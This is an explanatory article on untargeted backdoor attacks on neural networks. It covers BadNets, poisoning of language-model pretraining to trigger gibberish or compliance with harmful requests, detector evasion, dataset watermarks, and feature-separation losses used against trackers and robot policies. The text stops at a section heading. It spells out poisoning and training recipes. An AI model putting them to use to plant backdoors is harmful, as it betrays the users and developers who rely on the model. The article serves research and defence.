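# Untargeted backdoor attacks that separate triggered inputs from clean ones in feature space

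## What is a backdoor, and what makes one untargeted?

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model during training so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but fails on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph or a particular object in front of a robot's camera. The first demonstrations on deep neural networks date from 2017. Most work since has dealt with targeted backdoors, in which the trigger leads to one output that the attacker chose in advance. An untargeted backdoor only has to make the output wrong. One way to build one is to train the model so that its internal representation of an input changes sharply when the trigger appears. Researchers have tried this on object trackers and on models that control robots.

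Most of the vocabulary comes from image classifiers, which take an image and return one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. A classifier's inner layers turn the image into a vector of numbers, called the image's features. The last layer computes a score for each class by multiplying every feature by a weight for that class and adding up the results, and the model returns the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm goes through many labelled examples and adjusts all the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. Two images with nearly identical features get nearly identical scores, so after training, adding something to an image can change the answer only by changing the features.

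### How a backdoor gets in

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted one of the first backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, lit up a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where these images are always dark, and gave the copies a false label. They then trained an ordinary network on the originals and the copies together. In one series of tests, the lit pixel was meant to make the network read one digit as another, and they tried all 90 pairs. The error on clean digits (those without the lit pixel) was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the altered copies. In the worst of the 90 cases, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen label to 0.09% of the triggered digits.

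None of this requires a special training algorithm. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) write the loss as a sum over the clean examples plus the same kind of sum over the poisoned ones. The trigger appears only with the false label, which makes it a very useful cue, and a large network can learn this extra rule while keeping the ordinary ones. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit networks that respond specifically to the trigger. In a second network, for American road signs, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. So even this plain method gives triggered inputs features that set them apart from clean ones. An attacker who wants a wider gap can add a separation term to the loss that rewards distance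 between triggered and clean features.

The attacker wants the network to keep its normal clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and to fail reliably when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who tests the delivered network on private images and accepts it only if it reaches an agreed accuracy. Those images contain no triggers, so the test can't reveal the backdoor, but it will catch an attack that has damaged the network in general. Papers report failure on triggered inputs as the attack success rate, the share of those inputs on which the attack works as intended.

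The road-sign network misclassified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs when the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. Its average accuracy on clean signs was still 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without the backdoor. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

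### What the attacker controls

Researchers classify these attacks by how much of the training process the attacker controls. In a poison-only attack, the attacker can alter only the training data. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker also sets the loss function and runs the training. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected 20 attacks for a common test, of which 12 are poison-only, seven are training-controlled, and one is listed as both.

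*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes three real situations that these categories represent. In the first, a developer trains on a dataset published by a stranger, who controls only the data, and the developer can still inspect and clean the images. In the second, the developer sends data to an outside company for training, and the company can secretly change both the data and the training schedule. In the third, the developer downloads a finished model and knows nothing for certain about how it was trained. With each situation, the attacker has more options and the defender has fewer. Someone who trains the whole model can also use any attack that works through a dataset, but an attack that requires control of training can't be carried out through a dataset alone. Attacks with a separation term require that control, because someone who only adds images to a public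 dataset can't add a term to another person's loss.

Published datasets are a current concern for language models too. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned 2% to 10% of the examples in benchmarks and in the training sets developers use to improve their scores on them. They designed the data to raise benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to train on it. Scores rose in all 30 configurations they tried on two small open models, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of held-out triggered inputs. These backdoors were targeted. In one, the trigger was any text about AI, and the model was trained to label the sentiment of that text "negative".

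Practitioners also commonly download models. In the survey in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% said they fine-tune third-party models, meaning they train them further on their own data. Only 24.3% said they use no third-party models. Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American road signs and retrained its last layers to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean images. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. A network retrained from an American one without a backdoor scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on triggered ones.

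*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, also lists malicious code and direct changes to a model's weights, two routes that fit neither category neatly.

### Two conditions for success

A backdoored model f has to satisfy f(x) = y for nearly every clean input x, where y is the true class of x. Adding the trigger to x gives x′. A targeted backdoor succeeds on x′ when f(x′) = t, where t is the one class the attacker chose. An untargeted backdoor succeeds when f(x′) ≠ y, so with ten classes, any of the nine wrong classes counts as a success.

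Researchers have distinguished targeted from untargeted backdoor attacks from the start. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues wrote that an untargeted attack succeeds "as long as backdoored inputs are incorrectly classified", and they tested one. They gave each triggered road sign in the training data a random wrong label. The trained network correctly classified only 1.3% of triggered signs and 86.4% of clean ones. This experiment contradicts the claim in *CUBA* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) that all earlier backdoor attacks were targeted.

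An untargeted success rate needs a baseline because models without backdoors also make mistakes. The road-sign network with no backdoor classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly, but only 82.0% when the yellow square covered part of the sign. The square therefore has an untargeted success rate of 18% against this network. Accidental errors inflate a targeted success rate much less, because they count only when the model predicts the target class.

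Papers also use different baselines to decide whether an answer has changed. The formal threat model in *BadNets* compares the backdoored network's answer with an honestly trained network's, while other work compares the answers before and after the change to the image. The two comparisons are equivalent on inputs that the honest model classifies correctly, but on other inputs a changed answer can be a correction.

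### What it is easily confused with

**All-to-all backdoors.** Gu and colleagues also trained a digit network to classify every triggered digit i as i + 1. On average, 0.56% of triggered images did not receive their assigned label. Nearly every triggered image is therefore misclassified, which meets the untargeted condition, and the errors are not all in one class. But the attacker still chooses the output for each true class in advance. Li and colleagues express this choice as a function S from the true class y to the output. S(y) is constant when all triggered images are assigned to one class, and S(y) = (y + 1) mod K in the usual all-to-all case with K classes. An untargeted backdoor has no such predetermined function.

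Not everyone uses the term this way. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an untargeted attack as one in which the model misclassifies all triggered images. It relabels each triggered training image with either the next class or a random wrong one, and calls both versions untargeted. The next-class version is an all-to-all backdoor, so it helps to check how an attack described as "untargeted" assigns its labels.

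*Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) describes an attack in which the attacker waits until the model is in use to choose which wrong class it outputs. A second network, trained together with the classifier f, takes an image x and a desired class c and produces a faint pattern for that pair. The attack succeeds if f(T(c, x)) = c for every class c, where T(c, x) is the image with its pattern added. Success rates reached 100% in several experiments, but the attacker needs full control of training. Simply planting a separate patch for each class did not work well, because either clean accuracy or the success rate suffered.

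Over many uses, such a model may output every class, so someone who saw only a log of its errors could mistake its backdoor for an untargeted one. But the attacker chose the wrong class in each case. Wu and Zhang describe it as many targeted backdoors inside one model, which seems right. Later work, including *IU* (2026), calls attacks that control all classes "universal backdoors", a term that is easy to confuse with the universal perturbations described next.

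**Adversarial examples.** An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, after training, so that a model nobody has tampered with misclassifies it. Adversarial examples can also be targeted or untargeted, and the untargeted condition is the same, f(x′) ≠ y. They exploit a weakness that nobody planted, so the attacker has to search for it, usually by querying the model many times for each new image. A backdoor attacker has interfered with training and already knows the trigger, so they don't need to search afterwards.

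The resemblance is closest for universal perturbations, where one fixed pattern works on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed patterns that changed no pixel value by more than 10, in images whose largest values are around 250. The best of them changed the answer of a network with no backdoor on 93.7% of new images. Judged by its answers alone, such a network looks just like one with an untargeted backdoor. One test is to show the same pattern to another model that is known to have no backdoor. A universal perturbation often fools that model too, and a pattern computed for one network changed more than half the answers of each of five others. The yellow square, by contrast, lowered the accuracy of the road-sign network without a backdoor by only eight points. The test can fail because some attackers use a universal perturbation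 as their trigger, as Guo and colleagues point out.

Planting a backdoor also changes how a model misclassifies adversarial examples. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) made untargeted adversarial examples for a clean ten-class model and found that its wrong predictions were spread evenly over the classes. On models with a targeted backdoor, more than 40% of the wrong predictions were the backdoor's target class.

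Some attackers corrupt training data simply to make a model useless. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, calls this availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually exposes it because the damage appears on all inputs. An untargeted backdoor barely changes the accuracy that such monitoring measures. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) blurs this difference by describing the aim of an untargeted backdoor as lowering accuracy on all classes, which is true only of triggered inputs.

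### Why 90% can mean two different things

Suppose a test set has ten classes with equally many images in each, and every image carries the trigger. If the backdoor reduces the model to guessing, so that it returns each class with equal probability whatever the image shows, the model is right one time in ten and the untargeted attack success rate is 90%. If the model instead returns class 0 for every image, it is right only about the tenth of the images that belong to class 0, so the rate is again 90%. The two models get the same rate even though the first spreads its errors evenly across the classes and the secondmisclassifies everything into one class, as an ordinary targeted backdoor does.

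The table adds two more models and a column for targeted success with class 0 as the target. That column excludes images whose true class is 0, as Guo and colleagues do in their definition, because classifying a 0 as "0" doesn't show that the attack worked.

| Answer to a triggered input | Untargeted success (answer is wrong) | Targeted success (answer is class 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten classes, at random | 90% | 10% |
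| Always class 0 | 90% | 100% |
| The next class, y + 1, with 9 going to 0 | 100% | 11% |
| Any of the nine wrong classes, at random | 100% | 11% |

The targeted column distinguishes the guessing model from the one that always returns class 0, but only if the tester already suspects class 0. Neither column distinguishes the all-to-all model from one that picks a wrong class at random. That requires a measure of dispersion, meaning how evenly the wrong answers spread over the possible classes. Test conventions can change the figures too. If the untargeted test also left out images of class 0, the score of the model that always returns 0 would rise from 90% to 100% with no change in its behaviour.

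If a model's answer to triggered inputs does not depend on the true class, its success rate on K balanced classes is exactly 1 − 1/K, however it distributes its answers. This gives the 90% for ten classes, and 67% for three. To exceed this rate, the model has to avoid the right answer, so it must retain some information about what that answer is. The road-sign network with random wrong labels did retain such information, because its accuracy on triggered signs was below 2% in each of the three classes, whereas the three accuracies of a model that ignored the sign would add up to 100%.

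## Why would an attacker not choose the wrong answer?

A targeted backdoor is useful to a criminal because it gives them control over the output. If a trigger makes a face-recognition lock identify any wearer as the building manager, an intruder can walk in. If the trigger only makes the lock misidentify people, the door may open or stay shut, depending on whom the lock confuses them with. An attacker who gives up that control needs a reason, and the published attacks suggest several, some stronger than others.

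### Making an object disappear

An object detector returns a list of boxes around the objects in an image, each with a class label such as "person" or "stop sign". Someone trying to slip past a surveillance camera wants no box at all, so the choice of label doesn't matter to them. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, built such an attack by changing only the training data. They placed a white patch in the centre of some objects in COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs, and shrank the annotated boxes of those objects to zero width and height. They poisoned 5% of the data, and each patch covered 1% of its object's original box. Annotators often miss objects in crowded pictures, so a person checking the dataset could easily mistake the missing boxes for oversights.

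The team trained three detectors and scored them by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A detector scores higher when it finds objects, draws accurate boxes around them and labels them correctly.

| Detector | Honest training, clean images | Honest training, triggered images | Backdoored, clean images | Backdoored, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 35.2 | 36.9 | 10.6 |
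| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 7.7 |
| TOOD | 41.7 | 39.2 | 41.1 | 13.5 |

The white patch lowered the mAP of detectors trained without the backdoor by 2.2 to 4.3 points, so covering part of the object explains little of the drop. The backdoor lowered mAP on clean images by at most one point. Three other patch designs worked about as well on Faster R-CNN. We can't tell from mAP how many objects vanished, because a misplaced box or a wrong label also lowers it. On triggered images, the backdoored detectors still scored roughly a fifth to a third as high as those without the backdoor. Luo and colleagues also stuck a printed patch on real objects, including a pair of scissors and a mobile phone, and the backdoored Sparse R-CNN missed them in photographs. They show example pictures from this test but give no success rate.

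They call the attack untargeted because it has no target class, but the attacker has still chosen the outcome. Faster R-CNN sorts each candidate region of an image into one of the object classes or into "none of these". Gu and colleagues used the same design for their road-sign network, where "not a traffic sign" was one of the possible answers. The backdoor can be seen as sending patched objects to "none of these", which makes it very close to a targeted backdoor. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker's aim need not involve a named class, but an attacker who wants to be invisible has no use for unpredictable answers.

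### Making a language model produce gibberish

Gibberish is closer to an output that nobody chose, since the attacker decides only that the text will be useless. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) introduced this attack in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* and suggested a motive. A publisher who doesn't want chatbots to use its articles could put the trigger on its web pages, and a chatbot with the backdoor would produce gibberish whenever it retrieved one of those pages.

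They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 100 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the main experiment, they poisoned 0.1% of the training data. They then fine-tuned the models into chatbots in the usual way. The trigger still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, and without it the output was about as fluent as that of an unpoisoned model. The effect also persisted after fine-tuning when the poisoned share was 0.001%.

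Even 0.001% of a very large training set is a lot of text for one person to plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) tests whether the poisoned share of the training data matters at all. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest got over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then random tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times.

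They had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is high when the tokens are improbable given the text before them. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

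Neither the detector attack nor the gibberish attack relies on feature distance. Both are poison-only, so the attacker can't add a separation term to the loss.

The gibberish experiments may not reveal much about what attackers want. Anthropic writes in its account of the 2025 study that the researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it directly on a freshly trained model. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, usually shows up reliably only after further training on coding. Anthropic also describes the behaviours in the study as "low-stakes".

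A small number of poisoned documents can also be enough when the attacker chooses the model's behavior. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German, and another that makes a chat model comply with harmful requests. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. For the second backdoor, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They write that such targeted changes "may enable more potent forms of attack" than gibberish does.

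Some evidence suggests that backdoors that produce gibberish are easier to make durable. In the 2024 experiments, a backdoor meant to switch off a model's safety training did not survive that training, even with 0.1% of the data poisoned. But a backdoor that makes the model repeat its private instructions did survive, even though that behaviour is also tightly controlled. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their own backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into a product.

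### Attacking a model whose classes are unknown

A stronger reason not to choose a target is that the attacker may be unable to. Someone who publishes a model for others to adapt often can't know what they will use it for. When Gu and colleagues retrained their American road-sign network on Swedish signs, the classes went from three to five and no longer included "speed limit". They therefore counted the attack as successful if the Swedish network was accurate on clean signs and inaccurate on triggered ones.

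By that standard the first attempt was weak, since most triggered signs were still classified correctly. Before handing over the American network, the attacker could strengthen the connections leading into the neurons that respond to the trigger. A twentyfold increase lowered accuracy on triggered signs by another 16.5 points, to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs by 6.6 points.

In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) did the same with general-purpose language models of the BERT type, which developers adapt to tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or answering questions. During the model's general training, they paired trigger words with wrong answers that were either antonyms of the right word or words picked at random. The random words gave less control over the wrong answer but did more damage to the later tasks. Across ten types of task, the trigger reduced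 the adapted models' performance by as much as 100%.

They reasoned that every later task depends on the representation the general model computes, so a trigger that corrupts it will probably spoil any later task's answer. An attacker can apply the same idea more directly by adding a separation term, because pushing features apart requires no knowledge of any class. But the attacker can't predict the damage. The strengthened Swedish network still classified almost half of the triggered signs correctly, and an attacker who had known its five classes could have trained it to make a particular mistake.

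### Leaving no favoured output to find

A targeted backdoor makes the model give the same answer to very different images once they carry the trigger, and many defences look for this regularity. Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for a small pattern that would make the model assign most images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model is suspect. STRIP superimposes other pictures on an input and flags the input if the model's answer barely changes.

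If triggered images get many different wrong answers, such methods may have nothing to find. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Neural Cleanse works only against targeted backdoors, though they did not run it on their own models. Wu and Zhang say more broadly that backdoor defences assume a target and become useless without one. They add that errors spread over many classes are harder to spot statistically. An operator reading a log of mistakes would see no class that turns up suspiciously often.

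This is probably the best reason for an attacker who could have used a target class to avoid one, but it holds only if the errors scatter across classes. A backdoor that sends most triggered images to one class leaves the same trace as a targeted one, even if its designer calls it untargeted. Even when the errors scatter, the trigger still reliably changes the answer, and a defender can look for that change without knowing which class the answer changes to. Wu and Zhang use faint triggers that cover the whole picture and differ from image to image. Such triggers are hard to reconstruct with or without a target class, so when their attack escapes a detector, the lack of a target may not be the reason.

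### How dangerous is an error nobody chose?

Wu and Zhang call a purely untargeted backdoor "self-weakening" because a backdoor's power comes from control over the output. Their own attack is a compromise between targeted and untargeted attacks. In one version, the attacker picks a set of two or five classes, and the errors fall at random within it.

*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) treats the same weakness as an advantage. Someone who publishes a dataset for research only may suspect that a company has trained a commercial model on it. If the owner planted a backdoor in the dataset before publishing it, they can check whether the company's model reacts to the trigger. But if the backdoor is targeted, anyone who learns the trigger can steer every model trained on the data. Li and colleagues therefore designed a watermark that makes the model's wrong answers vary,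 and argue that it is harmless because nobody can determine those answers in advance. They accept that an attacker could misuse the method, but consider the threat minor because it is untargeted.

Their measurements make it hard to accept the description of these watermarks as "harmless". On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained on data with the more effective of their two watermarks misclassified 92.3% of triggered images. Its accuracy on clean images was 90.6%, against 92.5% for a model trained on the original data. To prove ownership, the owner compares the probability that the suspect model gives to an image's true class with and without the trigger. In the CIFAR-10 test, the trigger lowered this probability by 0.76 on average. The proof depends on this damage, so a harmless watermark of this kind could not establish ownership.

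Guo, Yiming Li (the first author of the 2022 paper) and colleagues made this objection a year later in *Domain Watermark* (2023). They argue that no backdoor watermark can be truly harmless, because it works by making a model fail on images it would otherwise get right. They allow that random errors may be "less harmful". To measure the harm, they define a harmful degree H, the share of verification images that the watermarked model misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, H was 1.00 for an ordinary targeted backdoor, and 0.85 and 0.89 for the two untargeted watermarks.

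They also propose an alternative watermark, which teaches a model to correctly classify some strangely altered images that other models get wrong. The owner then looks for unexpectedly correct answers. On CIFAR-10, the watermarked model classified 90.45% of these images correctly, compared with 13% for a model trained on other data, and H was 0.10. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet dataset, its accuracy was only 58.06%, still far above an ordinary model's 6%.

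H is a poor way to settle the dispute, however, because it counts every wrong answer equally. It is the same as the untargeted attack success rate, so it doesn't reflect the one benefit that Li and colleagues claim, that an outsider can't choose the error. The 0.85 is lower than 1.00 mainly because a model that answers at random is sometimes right. Li and colleagues' own measure shows how widely the answers scatter, but not how much harm a wrong answer does.

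How much control an attacker gives up by not choosing the wrong answer depends on the number of classes. With two classes, the attacker gives up none, because there is only one wrong answer. If a malware scanner answers either "safe" or "harmful", an untargeted backdoor makes it label every harmful file with the trigger "safe". With three classes, a random wrong answer is the one the attacker wants half the time.

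With many classes, unpredictability does protect people against an attacker who needs one particular answer. Suppose a lock recognizes 1,000 employees and the trigger makes it pick a wrong name at random. An intruder who needs to pass as the manager then has a 1 in 999 chance on each attempt. Here Wu and Zhang are right that unpredictability weakens the attack, and a targeted backdoor would be far worse. The protection shrinks if there are fewer classes and the attacker can keep trying. With ten classes, and errors that are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, the attacker would need nine attempts on average and would have about a 65% chance of succeeding within nine.

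In other systems, almost any error serves the attacker's purpose. The road-sign network that Gu and colleagues trained with random wrong labels misclassified nearly every triggered stop sign as a speed-limit or warning sign, neither of which requires a car to stop. Similarly, if a detector misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is in danger whatever the attacker intended.

Robots are a similar case, though it still matters whether the attacker can choose the wrong movement. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, points out that a wrong movement can have irreversible physical consequences and that one early mistake can spread through a long task. It also calls the step from backdoors that merely disrupt a robot to backdoors that make it carry out a chosen movement a critical shift. Both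 points seem right, because a robot that moves at random near people is dangerous, and one that makes a harmful movement when triggered is more dangerous still.

How easily people notice the failure also matters. A reader who gets a page of random characters knows at once that the model has failed and can ignore the output, so the gibberish backdoor mostly wastes time and makes the model less available. A wrong label is harder to notice because it looks like any other label, and downstream software will act on it.

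The untargeted watermark is therefore probably a much smaller risk than a targeted one for a model that sorts holiday photographs into hundreds of categories, but it isn't for a model that reads road signs. Guo and colleagues have the better argument for public datasets, because someone who publishes a dataset can't know which of these models other people will train on it.

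## How does training push triggered inputs away from clean ones?

An attacker who runs the training can make the gap between triggered and clean features a goal in its own right. They take each training image x, add the trigger to make a second image x′, and run both through the model. In general form, the loss they minimise is

average of ℓ(f(x), y) − λ × average of d(φ(x), φ(x′))

The first term is the ordinary task loss ℓ, which compares the model's prediction for the clean image with the correct label y. The second is the separation term, where φ(x) is the vector of features that a chosen layer computes from x, and d is the distance between two such vectors. The positive number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to distance relative to accuracy. Because the separation term is subtracted, training reduces the loss by increasing the distance.

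With a separation term, the clean image has its correct label and the triggered image has none, so the attacker doesn't have to choose what the model should answer when the trigger is present. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, need a rule that gives each triggered image a wrong label, even if the rule is to pick one at random. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, train robot policies on triggered scenes paired with malicious movements chosen beforehand. The drawback of leaving triggered images unlabeled is that nothing in the loss requires the model's answers to them to be wrong.

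Two published attacks have this form. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses it against object trackers, which follow one object through a video. *BadVLA* (2025) applies it to vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

*BadVLA* first gives two more direct formulas for a backdoor. One lowers the probability of the correct movement when the trigger is present, and the other raises the probability of a particular malicious movement. The paper treats them as versions of the same goal, but the first describes an untargeted backdoor and the second a targeted one. The loss used in training contains neither probability and rewards only the distance between the features of triggered and clean inputs, so the attack succeeds only if the later layers turn that distance into a bad movement.

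### Which layer and which distance

Li and colleagues first tried an attack with false labels, and its weakness explains their choice of layer. The trackers they attacked use one network, the backbone, to compute features for both the template, which shows the object in the first frame, and the search region, which is the part of the current frame where the object is likely to be. A classification branch then scores candidate boxes by how likely they are to contain the object. Two of the three trackers have further branches, such as one that adjusts the box's position.

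The label-based attack swaps the right and wrong boxes in triggered frames, which trains only the classification branch to fail. In the two trackers with extra branches, the network learned the false labels, but the distance between triggered and clean features stayed level or shrank.

Every branch uses the backbone's output, so increasing the distance there affects them all. In SiamFC++, a tracker with three branches, the loss of the box-position branch differed between triggered and clean frames by 0.05 with no backdoor, 0.03 after the label-based attack, and 0.54 after the attack on the features. The separation term adds the distance for the template to the distance for the search region. SiamRPN++ uses features from several backbone layers, so for that tracker the term averages the distance over those layers.

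*BadVLA* divides a VLA policy into three modules. The perception module computes features from the camera image, the language model processes them, and the action module produces the movement. The paper measures distance at the output of the perception module. In its main experiments, training changes only the layer that converts image features into input for the language model.

A gap this early in the model could close before the output if the later layers did not respond to the features that the trigger changes, but training on clean images does not particularly encourage this.

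The two papers also measure distance differently. Li and colleagues use the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors' features. *BadVLA* uses the squared L2 distance, the sum of the squared differences, which gives more weight to large changes in a few features. For example, changing one feature by 4 and changing four features by 1 each both give an L1 distance of 4, but the squared L2 distances are 16 and 4.

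Squaring also makes the separation speed up, because training follows the slope of the loss. The slope of u² is 2u, so a feature that has moved twice as far gets twice the push, while with L1 the push is the same at any distance.

With either distance, training pushes each feature further in the direction the trigger already moves it, enlarging an effect that was small and accidental before the attack. This is a simplification, because training changes the weights and so moves the features only indirectly. But neither distance contains information about the boundaries between classes, so neither can direct a feature towards a wrong answer.

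### What keeps the clean features in place

When Zhou and colleagues train a policy to make a chosen movement, the loss for that movement can't fall below zero, so there is less left to reduce as it gets close. A separation term has no lower limit. Suppose the attacker measures distance at the last layer before the scores. If training doubles every feature and halves every weight that multiplies those features, the scores stay the same, but the L1 distance between triggered and clean features doubles and the squared L2 distance quadruples. Repeating this would lower the loss indefinitely without changing any of the model's answers. Training could also increase the distance in ways that leave the model unable to handle clean images. The attacker therefore needs something to hold the clean features in place.

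Li and colleagues rely on the task loss for this. They alternate between steps that increase the feature distance and larger steps that reduce the tracking loss on clean frames. The method needs no explicit weight λ because the relative size of the two kinds of step plays the same role. The tracking loss keeps the tracker's outputs on clean frames accurate, but the tracker's features can still drift as long as the later layers adapt to them.

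In SiamFC, the simplest of the three trackers, the distance grew from 0.58 after the first pass through the training data to 8.47 after the thirtieth, and was still 8.46 after the fiftieth. The two losses may have reached a balance, but the training steps also shrank throughout, which alone could have stopped the growth.

*BadVLA* anchors the features themselves. The team keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a reference and trains the perception module with the loss

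average of ‖φ(x) − φ_ref(x)‖² − α × average of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖²

where the double bars with the exponent 2 stand for the squared L2 distance, φ_ref(x) is the frozen copy's features for the clean image, and α is the weight of the separation term. The first half replaces the task loss. It penalises any movement of the clean features away from where they started, so this stage uses no labels of any kind, not even correct ones.

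A rough calculation shows that this anchor blocks the doubling trick. Before the attack, the measured cosine similarity between clean and triggered features was 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. If the two vectors are equally long, the squared distance between them is 2 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.04 times their squared length. In units of that squared length, multiplying all features by c adds (c − 1)² to the loss through the anchor and subtracts 0.04αc² through the separation term. With α = 1, the loss is lowest at c ≈ 1.04, which enlarges the features by only about 4%. To gain much distance, training has to move the triggered features while leaving the clean ones almost where they were.

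The anchor doesn't limit how far the triggered features can move, so even this loss has no lowest value in principle. In practice, their movement is limited because the same weights compute both the clean and the triggered features, which makes it hard to move one set very far without disturbing the other, and because training stops after a fixed number of steps.

A second stage freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the policy on clean images with the correct movements. The procedure never pairs a triggered image with any movement, correct or incorrect.

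Removing parts of the method shows what each contributes. With every part in place, the policy completed an average of 95.9% of clean tasks across four groups of simulated tasks. Without the anchor, the average fell to 74.2%, and to 38.3% in the group with the longest tasks, even though the second stage gave the later layers a chance to adapt. Without the separation term, the trigger had almost no effect.

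Leaving out the second stage reduced success on clean tasks to zero in all four groups. The paper implies that the starting models could already do these tasks. If so, the first stage changes clean features too much for the original later layers to use them, even though the anchor is meant to hold those features in place, and the second stage repairs the damage.

After the first stage, the cosine similarity between clean and triggered features was 0.21, so the angle between them had grown from about 11 degrees to about 78. The paper says that the loss maps triggered inputs to an "orthogonal subspace", but the loss has no term that favors a right angle. The squared distance between vectors of equal length is greatest when they point in opposite directions.

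*TMT* (2026), which introduces a detector for backdoors in robot policies, independently plots the vectors entering the language model of a policy with this backdoor. The triggered vectors are shifted relative to the clean ones, but the two groups overlap. The plot uses t-SNE, a method for drawing long vectors in two dimensions that mostly keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances. The overlap therefore doesn't contradict the measured angle, but it is evidence against a clear gap between the two groups.

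### What later layers do with features they have never seen

In both attacks, the later layers learn their task from clean features. Their outputs for features elsewhere in the space don't affect the task loss, so training never corrects them. *BadVLA* concludes that a triggered input leads to actions that are "semantically incoherent, random, or behaviorally divergent". The lack of training on such features is a good reason to expect poor outputs, but not random ones. A trained network performs a fixed calculation, and it may well produce the same output for all features in some remote part of the space.

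*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers drives a ReLU network's confidence in one class toward 100%. A ReLU network alternates between weighted sums and a step that sets negative numbers to zero, so it divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Inside each region, every class score is a linear function of the input. As the input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each score changes at a constant rate, and the class with the fastest-rising score pulls ahead of the rest. The proof relies on the weak condition that no two classes have identical weights in any region.

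Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. But features often have no maximum, and the layers after the backbone form a network whose input is the feature vector. If that network is of the ReLU type, the theorem applies to it. When such a network receives features that have been displaced very far, it predicts one class with high confidence, and the direction of the displacement determines which class.

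The theorem doesn't cover the language model inside a VLA policy, because that model isn't built the way the theorem assumes. It also rescales each vector before processing it, so the direction of a displacement probably matters more there than its length.

In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that the trigger adds the same component to a robot policy's internal vectors for all parts of the camera image. If this component is large enough, it masks the differences between those parts, and the policy loses the detail it needs to tell the object it should grasp from the table behind it.

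To look for this, Fu and colleagues compute an uncertainty for each part of the image, V/(E + 2V), where V is the number of possible outputs and E is a total that grows with the scores the model gives them. If E is V for one part of an image and 3V for another, their uncertainties are 1/3 and 1/5, which are easy to tell apart. If the trigger adds 20V to both totals, the uncertainties become 1/23 and 1/25, or about 0.043 and 0.040. In backdoored policies, they found that the trigger made uncertainty nearly uniform across the image in the late layers.

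Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in policies with Zhou and colleagues' backdoor, which uses chosen movements and no separation term. The pattern therefore seems to be a common effect of visual triggers on these policies, not specific to training for distance. They also say that their argument gives conditions under which the effect would occur, not a law for all such models.

### A worked example with two features

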